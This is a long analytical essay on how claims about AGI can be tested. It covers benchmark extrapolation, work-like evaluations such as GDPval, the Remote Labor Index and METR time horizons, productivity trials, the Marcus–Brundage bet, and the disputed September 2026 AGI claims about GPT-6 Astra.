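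The method of prediction can also fail outside the range. Tree methods like the ones Zhu tried usually can't predict a score above the highest in their training data, since they mostly average past results. Straight lines will eventually predict more than 100%. Even a curve that fits well can do this. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores on several benchmarks, and the curve that best fitted the programming benchmark levelled off at 104%.

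Earlier models' scores sometimes provide almost no basis for predicting later ones. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, for example, every leading model scored below 1%, so a formula would have had hardly any differences between models to use in predicting Astra's results six months later. A framework can reduce this risk by including tests on which current models already differ, and by stating the highest score at which anyone has checked a prediction.

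## Checking claims about real work

A framework that ranks models consistently and predicts their results on other tests may be a poor guide to paid work. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this about the Google DeepMind framework. They expect each of its ten faculties to matter in practice. For example, a system that can't plan should struggle with long projects, and one with little social understanding should struggle with complicated dealings between people. But they write that "empirical work is still needed to demonstrate these relationships". That work needs a measure other than test scores, such as whether a client accepts the result or how long a job takes.

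### Why early claims are hard to test

The claim that an AI system above the median adult on all ten faculties can do most jobs is stronger than anything Burnell and colleagues write, but it resembles much of what people say about AGI. It doesn't specify which jobs it covers, what counts as doing one, how much help the system may have, or by what date the system should be able to do them. Nobody has measured a system with that profile, so there is nothing to observe yet. If such a system did badly, a defender of the claim could blame the harness, the system's users, or companies that were slow to adopt it.

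Explanations for a low score are sometimes correct. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the first models to take the Remote Labor Index, a test made of freelance projects, had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. These limits may partly explain their low scores. But if a claim's defenders can choose an explanation after seeing the result, no result could count against the claim.

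Here is one way to rewrite the claim so that it could fail. The numbers are only examples.

| Original wording | Replacement |
|---|---|
| A system above the median adult on all ten faculties | A named product with published scores above the median on all ten, in the harness that its developer sells |
| can do | completes at least 80% of assignments to a standard the employer accepts, with at most 30 minutes of human help per working day |
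| most jobs | in at least 23 of the 44 occupations in GDPval, on 200 assignments from employers' recent records in each |
| (no date) | within six months of the scores' publication |

Anyone who thinks 80% is too lenient has a specific threshold to dispute. The developer chose the harness and the researchers supply the assignments, so neither a bad harness nor slow adoption can explain a failure.

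This version can't be tested until a product with the right profile exists. A related claim can be tested sooner, namely that among products on sale today, those with better planning scores complete more multi-week assignments than equally capable products with worse scores. If that is false, the claim about most jobs loses much of its support. The claim about most jobs could still be true, since planning might matter only above some level that no current product reaches, but its defenders would need to give a reason to expect that.

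### Different verdicts on the same models

The developers of GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizon all present their results as relevant to real work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of office tasks, which were written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. As of February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best official score, winning or tying 74% of comparisons. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length and left out context.

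For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 existing projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis, and took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours to complete. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

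When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had set a record of 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives 16.1%.) The harness had also changed, and each model could now spend up to 24 hours on a project, use more than 30 professional applications, and revise its work after criticism from a second agent. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. Better models probably explain much of the rise, but the published figures aren't enough to separate their effect from that of the new setup.

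METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. Skilled people do the tasks first, and their times define the length. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and programs do most of the scoring. METR then fits a curve of the form

P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, β is how steeply success falls with length, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the model would complete 77% of three-hour tasks, 50% of twelve-hour tasks and 23% of 48-hour tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

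The measures give very different impressions of the same model:

| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% won | 1.7% | About 3.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% won or tied | 2.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 4.2% | About 12 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 finished about one in 24 projects on the Remote Labor Index, where the median project takes 11.5 hours. Someone who read only the last column might expect it to finish about half of all twelve-hour jobs.

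Task length doesn't explain such gaps well. In GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. Models fail at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. So a time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't transfer to freelance work in general, and perhaps no single horizon describes such varied work.

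The kind of output matters more. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index favours work that evaluators can look at or listen to. In the first round of the index, 18% of the agents' deliverables included corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Several of the successes were in writing, audio, image generation and code for charts. A high score on GDPval and a low score on the Remote Labor Index can therefore both be accurate, because a model can be close to professional standard at memos and far from it at animation.

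The third difference is who judges the work and how. Automatic tests don't measure whether code is readable or fits the rest of a project. In August 2025, METR examined this using 18 tasks from open-source software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests for 38% of them, but none of it was ready for the project to accept without more work. A time horizon based on automatic tests may therefore overstate how much finished work a model can deliver.

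Human judges do not always agree either. Two professionals grading the same GDPval comparison agreed 71% of the time. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work they saw was a failure. Two judges who each accepted 2% of the work at random would agree 96% of the time, so the 94.4% figure is weak evidence of how well evaluators would agree on borderline work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex. A statistic that corrects for chance agreement would help, but *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported none. Caban chose the papers to cover typical failures, so the share in the whole field may differ.

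Replacing human judges with a language model can make the scores less accurate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four earlier models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, where people gave 6.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8%, where people gave 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are bad at operating 3D software.

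This also weakens a comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models learn new games, but the differences on work-like tasks were small and mixed. Astra did better on a test of business workflows (69% against 60%) and on one with professional documents (31% against 27%). On GDPval-AA v2, however, Artificial Analysis (2026) found Astra about 45 Elo points below Sol, which means that Sol's work should win about 56% of their matchups. Astra took fewer turns per GDPval-AA task than Sol (24 against 45), so a different setup might remove this deficit.

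In a similar contrast, GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on the framework by Hendrycks and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Remote Labor Index, but completed 1.7% of the index's projects. Mazeika and colleagues link many failures on the index to weaknesses that the framework describes, such as agents' inability to check their own audiovisual work. That link is plausible, but they identified it after seeing the failures. The framework would have stronger support if someone had used it to predict which projects each model would fail.

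### From good output to time saved

Even a reliable GDPval score isn't a measure of productivity, because someone has to check the model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the model's time, R the time for review, w the model's win rate, and H the time the professional needs without AI. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of comparisons, so T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. GPT-5 produces its output 90 times as fast as a person, but the professional finishes only 1.12 times as fast.

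By the same formula, the model saves time only if w · H is larger than M + R, which here requires a win rate of about 28%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of comparisons, so using it would have made the work slower. GPT-5.2 has a rate of 71% if ties count as good enough, which would make the work about 1.75 times as fast. If review still took 109 minutes, a model whose work was always acceptable would make it only about 3.6 times as fast.

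These estimates are rough. They may understate the benefit of using a model, because professionals probably get quicker at review with practice, can often repair a draft instead of starting again, and would also have to check work done by people. They may also overstate it, because the formula leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that reviewers miss. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Still, the formula shows how a large improvement in a benchmark score can produce a small improvement at work, and why the improvement at work depends on review as well as on the model.

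### What happened when people used the tools

METR directly tested how AI affects working time in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of about five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

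Randomisation makes this trial much stronger evidence than a comparison between developers who choose to use AI and those who don't, since the two groups may differ in other ways. The trial shows that models with impressive coding scores could slow down experts on code they knew well, and that workers' estimates of how much time they save are a poor substitute for measuring it. It doesn't show that the coding benchmarks were wrong, because solving a problem alone and speeding up an expert are different outcomes. Its findings also don't apply to beginners, unfamiliar code or the much stronger models of 2026.

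METR repeated the study with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. The ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are compatible with no effect. METR warned that the sample had become biased. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the true time saved was larger than the estimate.

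As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, so the best experiments for checking a framework in real workplaces may become impractical just when their results matter most. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole teams at random, or by comparing two AI systems instead of comparing AI with no AI. The second option suits a framework better, because a framework's scores are supposed to distinguish between systems.

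Saving time on tasks also doesn't necessarily increase final output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If the first two figures apply to the same developers, they did up to 2.8 times as much coding but produced only 1.3 times as many releases.

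One possible reason is that coding is only part of making a release. Suppose it takes 36% of the time, and testing, review and deciding what to build take the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77 of what it was, which allows 1.3 times as many releases. Alternatively, developers may put more into each release, or write a lot of code they never use.

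Someone using coding benchmarks might therefore have accurately predicted the amount of code written but badly overestimated the number of new products. Still, a 30% increase in releases is large, and flat downloads don't prove that the extra software is worthless, since people have limited time to try new programs. Because the result covers AI tools as a group, it also can't show whether a model that scores higher on some AGI framework would have produced more releases than a lower-scoring one.

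### When sound studies don't form a chain

Getting from a framework's score to a claim about jobs takes several steps. The score has to reflect an ability, the ability has to improve work on real tasks, the improvement has to survive human review, and the reviewed work has to change what a business produces. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for each step doesn't automatically add up to good evidence for the whole. He uses the word "projectibility" for whether an inference from observed cases to particular unobserved ones is warranted, and states his main principle as

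Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ may each have enough support even if the combined inference, from the start of C₁ to the end of C₂, does not.

A claim about real work can fail because results from separate steps don't combine into evidence about the whole job. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts and, in a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product that searches a legal database. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable. The product might miss a decisive case in one memo out of five, and neither study would detect it, because the first didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations.

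To find such gaps, Reynolds recommends writing down five things for the end of one step and the start of the next: the system or workflow, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome, and the period. If any differ, someone has to supply evidence that the difference doesn't matter.

GDPval compares the outputs of unaided models on self-contained tasks. METR's first trial used older models and measured how long developers with AI tools took to change large programs. Because of these differences, GDPval does not show that AI makes programmers faster, and the trial does not show that GDPval is wrong.

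Steps can also meet and still not combine. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether a defect remains after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B)

A study of review usually reports P(Z | D), the chance that a defect survives, averaged over all systems. Using it here assumes that reviewers catch defects equally well whichever system made them. An invented example, in which each system writes 1,000 drafts, shows what happens if they don't:

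| System | Defective drafts | Caught in review | Defects left | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower benchmark score | 300 | 291 | 9 | 30 |
| Higher benchmark score | 100 | 69 | 31 | 10 |

Reviewers catch 360 of the 400 defects, or 90%. After review, the higher-scoring system's work still has more than three times as many defects as the other's, because its mistakes are harder to spot. Applying the 90% average to both systems would have led someone to expect a third as many. Both original findings, that the higher-scoring system writes better drafts and that reviewers catch 90% of defects, are still correct.

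Legal research offers a real example of a missing step. Vendors advertised their tools as free of invented material because the tools searched trusted databases. A later evaluation, which Reynolds cites, found that tools from two leading companies gave answers containing invented material to more than 17% of queries.

Caban describes accumulating errors with a simpler formula, V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃, where the terms are the validity of the tasks, of the simulated users and of the grading. If these are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, total validity is at most 0.42. He presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and the result is hard to interpret because validity has no natural unit. If one step doesn't connect to the next, as in the first legal example, multiplying percentages hides the gap. His examples of errors are more useful than the formula. In one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did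 nothing passed 38% of the time. In another study, agents' success rates changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

Reynolds' principle may seem obvious, and he accepts that existing theories of validity already have room for it. His standard doesn't require a complete chain of matching studies, which few decisions have. A law firm can skip the benchmark and test one product on a sample of its own cases. In his hypothetical example, one defect remains in 200 reviewed memos on one type of question and 18 remain in 200 on another. The firm could reasonably adopt the product for the first type only, without deciding whether the model has general legal ability.

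That shortcut works for the firm because it needs an answer about only one workflow. Someone who wants to use an AGI framework to predict what will happen across hundreds of occupations, most of which nobody has sampled, can't use it. Their predictions depend on a link between a system's score and how well it does the work. Testing that link requires several systems with different scores doing the same work. A study of a single product can't test it, because the product's score is the same for every memo and so can't explain why some memos are good and others bad.

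### A study that could start now

Researchers could run such a test with existing systems. The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues are a practical starting point because their tests and scoring instructions are already public.

1. Choose at least ten products from different developers, including some that are weak for their release date, and score each one on the framework.
2. Name a few jobs that should depend on different abilities, such as a month of bookkeeping for one client, drawing up floor plans, answering customers' complaints and writing research memos.
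3. Use the scores to predict what share of assignments each product will complete in each job, and publish the predictions.
4. Draw assignments from employers' recent records, including the follow-up questions and revisions. Give the same ones to every product and to people who do that job, and record how much is acceptable and how many hours of supervision it takes.
5. Compare the predictions with the results, and with simpler predictions from release date or from the framework's total score alone.

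The most informative products are those with similar totals and different profiles. For example:

| Product | Total | Memory | Visual processing | Bookkeeping | Floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 8 | 3 | Should do better than B | Should do worse than B |
| B | 60 | 3 | 8 | Should do worse than A | Should do better than A |

Neither the total nor the release date could predict that A and B would swap places between the two jobs. If they do, and other pairs do the same, the separate domains probably measure something that matters at work. If one product is better at both jobs, the profile's prediction was wrong for that pair, and the framework's users may be tracking distinctions that make no practical difference.

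The study would be affordable. With ten products, four jobs and 100 assignments per job, experts would review 4,000 pieces of work. At GDPval's average of $86 per review, that would cost $344,000. Paying people to do the 400 assignments at $361 each would cost another $144,000. Computing would cost at most another $200,000, at the $50 per project that the Center for AI Safety allows for most models. Month-long assignments would cost more than GDPval's average, and a second reviewer would double the cost of review.

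More assignments wouldn't make up for too few products. As Reynolds points out, the independent cases in such a study are the products, so 4,000 completed assignments from ten products still provide only ten data points on whether scores predict success within a job. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 with ten products, but only about 0.44 with twenty. Testing twenty products on 50 assignments per job would therefore be better than testing ten on 100.

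Researchers should also run some of the assignments with a second harness (the software around the model). If the framework's predictions fail with both, it will be much harder to attribute the failure to the harness.

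## Fixing the conditions in advance and choosing who judges

Researchers who publish predictions before a study risk being proved wrong publicly. People who claim that a system is or isn't AGI rarely take that risk, because they can usually choose the test after seeing the results.

Suppose there are seven tests of general intelligence, and a narrow system has a 10% chance of passing each one by a shortcut. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, and one pass is enough for anyone who wants to announce AGI. Likewise, a general system that passes each test 90% of the time has about a 52% chance of failing at least one, which a determined critic could cite. Both figures would be lower in practice because real tests overlap, but there are also more than seven tests to choose from. The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, lists seven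 from a single 2020 survey, including the Turing test, and about ten others.

### What to settle before anyone sees the results

Anyone who plans to apply an AGI framework should write down six things first:

1. Which system is on trial, including its version, its harness and whether other models may help it.
2. Which tasks it will face. Evaluators who need to keep the tasks secret can lodge them with a third party, so that nobody can swap them later.
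3. What counts as passing, including the number of attempts. A system with a 5% chance of passing has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.
4. The deadline. A prediction without one can't turn out wrong, since its supporters can always wait another year.
5. Who settles disputes about the result.
6. Which results would count against the framework itself.

People usually forget to specify which results would count against the test itself. We learn something about a system from its failure only if the test is good. There would be reason to doubt a test if most well-educated adults failed it, if a small network trained on one kind of puzzle passed, or if the systems that passed did no better at real work than those that failed. Whoever proposes the test should say beforehand what they would do in each case, such as lowering the threshold or making a narrower claim.

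Later changes are still allowed, but each one should come with a date and a reason, and should apply only to results that nobody has seen yet.

### Ten tasks and a bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks at three levels of difficulty:

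- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- The most proficient people: write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

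If AI systems can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel that both men accept will decide who won. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they don't claim that fewer would be evidence against it. To reach eight, a system that did all six easier tasks would still need to do two of the four hardest, which hardly any person could manage. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. That is a good reason not to use the list as a definition of AGI, but it doesn't make a pass weaker evidence of generality.

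The panel has a lot left to decide. The task descriptions use words such as "engaging" and "reliably" without giving a pass rate. The rules forbid using ten completely separate systems but don't specify whether three would be allowed. The panel can also credit a task that nobody has tried, if it thinks a system could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This is fair to tasks with no commercial value, but the judges have to guess how an attempt would turn out. If a system clearly managed six tasks, clearly failed one and left the judges divided over three, its total could be anywhere from six to nine.

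More exact rules create other problems. After Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers that rely on mathematics already in computer-checkable libraries, and required success on all 20. A system that converts each proof correctly 97% of the time has only a 54% chance of converting all 20 correctly.

Other people could at least forecast the result, because the bet has a deadline. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows that in early 2025, 54 users of the forecasting site gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus also made a forecast with an earlier deadline. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

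### A forecasting question, a thought experiment and a contract

Metaculus also has a question about when the first general AI system will appear, and its long-standing criteria are much more exact. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial questioners, assemble a detailed model car from instructions if given suitable robotic parts, average at least 90% on a large multiple-choice exam with at least 75% in every subject, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

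Two people applying these criteria would probably agree on whether a system met them, but they might not agree that meeting them meant AGI. A system that did every office job better than people wouldn't qualify until it could also build the car, whereas Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks.

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much more ambitious test in 2026. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, his idea is to train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (the article prints 1950, evidently a slip). If the system succeeds, Hassabis said, "it's AGI".

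Current language models have read about general relativity, so running Hassabis's test would require training a new one on far less text than today's models use. The result would be hard to interpret, because the shortage of text might explain a failure, and testers who already knew the answer might have helped the system succeed. Einstein published a calculation of how gravity bends light in 1911, so the month of a 1911 cutoff would affect how much the system had left to discover. Hassabis did not name a judge, limit the number of attempts or say what would count as finding the theory.

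The test also fits poorly with his own definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. Nearly every human would fail it, and a system that passed might still be unable to follow a film. Passing would be very strong evidence of scientific creativity but only fairly indirect evidence of other cognitive abilities.

The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, had more practical importance, because commercial rights depended on it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, traces it through public documents and reports:

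- Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI itself reportedly made the initial decision on whether it had reached AGI.
- In October 2025, the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offering its models through Microsoft's cloud, would last until AGI. OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration.
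- In April 2026, they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and announced that the remaining payments would no longer depend on technological milestones.

The April announcement doesn't say whether the panel still has a role or why the companies changed the terms. Under the new terms, the payments no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI when its president said in September that he thought it had.

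The 2025 arrangement was better than letting OpenAI decide alone. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so each had a reason to examine the other's case. But the panel, as announced, only verified declarations. It could have stopped a premature one, but apparently could do nothing if OpenAI never declared AGI. Outsiders also couldn't inspect the whole contract or appeal against a verdict.

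| | Marcus–Brundage bet | Metaculus question | Einstein test | OpenAI–Microsoft clause, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Any, but not ten separate ones | One unified system | A model with knowledge up to 1911 | Chosen by OpenAI when it declares AGI |
| Tasks | Ten | Four | One | Not public |
| Threshold | Eight of ten | All four | Coming up with general relativity | Not public |
| Deadline | End of 2027 | None, since the question asks for a date | None | None for the exclusive rights |
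| Judge | Panel that both sides accept | Metaculus | Not named | Expert panel, after OpenAI's declaration |
| Results that would count against the test | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not public |

The bet comes closest to a full set of conditions, but Marcus and Brundage don't say what they would conclude if a system did eight of the tasks and couldn't do an ordinary week of office work.

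### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing about the model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age. He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and didn't use the term AGI.

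Brockman and Huang fixed only one of the six conditions, the system, and they didn't specify its harness. The Next Web reports that Brockman relied on one of OpenAI's own phrases, "systems generally smarter than humans", which leaves much unspecified. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans the phrase refers to, what the systems must be smarter at, and with which tools.

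Huang's earlier remarks make his standard even harder to identify. According to TechSpot, he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, pointing to the success of OpenClaw, a tool for AI agents, and saying that an AI could run a billion-dollar company. If AGI had arrived by then, Astra can't be what achieved it. On an earnings call in August, he called the milestone senseless.

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester quotes him. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) adds that he thought Astra still fell short of conventional definitions of AGI. He also estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria in the bet, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. As one of the two bettors, he has a stake in that count, and the panel decides the result.

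Forrester objects that Marcus also helped write the ten-domain definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, yet turned to the harder list when Huang made his claim. The objection is partly fair, because Marcus chose between the two standards after seeing Astra's results. But both existed before Astra, so he didn't invent one to exclude it. He could have avoided suspicion by applying both.

Some of the sceptics' predictions were as loose as the claims they answered. On the day of the release, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A few odd failures would prove Walsh right, even if almost everyone else called the system an AGI.

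### What was measured, and on which system

AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence on 10 September. It contains several kinds of evidence, which are easy to run together:

| Kind of evidence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Independent tests of Astra | ARC Prize's results on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Astra's scores as OpenAI reports them | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 41.4% on AutomationBench |
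| Results from earlier GPT models | The Turing test, and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain through its design |
| Results from a different system | A proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow |
| No direct evaluation of Astra | Some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence |

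The earlier GPT results make it reasonable to expect Astra to do well on the same tests, since newer models are usually better. But they don't replace testing Astra, because a developer can train a new model to behave differently in conversation.

The Navier–Stokes result is the easiest to misuse. OpenAI announced it within days of the AGI claims and said that an unreleased internal model, more capable than Astra, had produced the proof. Independent mathematicians still had to check it. The result is relevant to what OpenAI can build, but Huang's claim was about Astra. Astra formalised and verified this one proof, which resembles the last task on Marcus and Brundage's list, but that task requires success on 20 out of 20 proofs across different areas of mathematics.

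### What a rapid rise was supposed to mean

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in spring 2026, the best models scored below 1%. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, told Fast Company at the time that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. Within six months Astra had reached 62.7% even on the less favourable harness, which counts as real progress by the standard Chollet set in advance.

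He had not said that a high score would mean AGI had arrived. ARC Prize had also written at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so its refusal in September to call Astra an AGI was consistent. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that the evidence wasn't there yet. But Semafor had told its readers that the test would provide a warning when true AGI arrives. Readers who remembered that could understandably think ARC Prize had changed its standard after seeing the result.

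Chollet's statement, at least as Semafor reports it, gave no numbers for how fast a rise would have to be or how much progress it would represent, so people who agree he was right can still disagree about how close Astra is to AGI.

ARC Prize also reports that one of its own predictions failed. Before the launch, it expected that even AI systems that solved a game would need many more actions than people. With the more favourable harness, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. One explanation is that Astra learns new things about as efficiently as people do. Another is that short games with fixed rules don't test the kind of learning that people are still better at. ARC Prize didn't say in advance which explanation it would accept, and its post gives some support to both, calling the result a milestone but also pointing out how limited the games are.

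The foundation says its benchmarks measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI, and it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. These may be useful to measure, but most people don't produce major innovations, and self-improvement of this kind has no human baseline because people can't rewrite their own brains. If the next benchmark requires abilities most people lack, a low score will no longer show a gap between AI and people.

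### An attempt to audit the definitions

Fortune (2026) reports that after Huang's post, Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, since Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and expected to supply it with 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web. This doesn't make the claim false, but a claim made without a definition or a test rests on the speaker's authority, and a financial interest is a good reason to give that authority less weight.

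In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure, called DAF-AGI, for examining definitions of AGI and the interests behind them. It rates a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Test: does it lead to a test on whose result competent people would agree?
- Breadth: does it require ability across very different areas, or in unfamiliar conditions?
- Autonomy: does it state clearly whether a system must act on its own?
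- Comparison: does it specify which people, or which other standard, the system has to match?
- Stability: does a result still mean the same thing after someone revises the definition?

By design, the procedure produces no total score. Aguilera Briones demonstrates it on five families of definition and on the position that AGI has no single definition, then asks whether each would support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence about these systems comes from 2024 and 2025.

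| Family | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the choice of tasks is favourable |
| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undetermined without evidence of AI replacing labour |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No; the systems rated "Emerging" |
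| Ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| No single definition | Low | – | – | – | – | Refuses to answer |

The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the claim sound as though a model has met a demanding standard when it has met only a lenient one. Someone who measures performance on tasks can pick tasks on which a model beats such a person. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same adult as their standard but require a match in all ten domains, which no system had achieved.

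Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, devised the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that this does not amount to validation. Validation would require other people to score the same definitions independently and to apply the procedure to cases that someone else had chosen. The performance definition that gets the worst ratings is one that Aguilera Briones assembled from common formulations, and nobody had proposed it.

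Some of the other ratings look too generous. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals, so under the procedure's own rules their definition arguably deserves only "partial" for the test. The "high" rating for Chollet's family of definitions looks generous too. It was given because the ARC benchmarks are concrete and repeatable, but Astra has since scored almost full marks on one of them, and ARC Prize still doesn't regard the question of AGI as settled. If a second scorer lowered both ratings, the strict definitions would differ much less from the rest in their scores.

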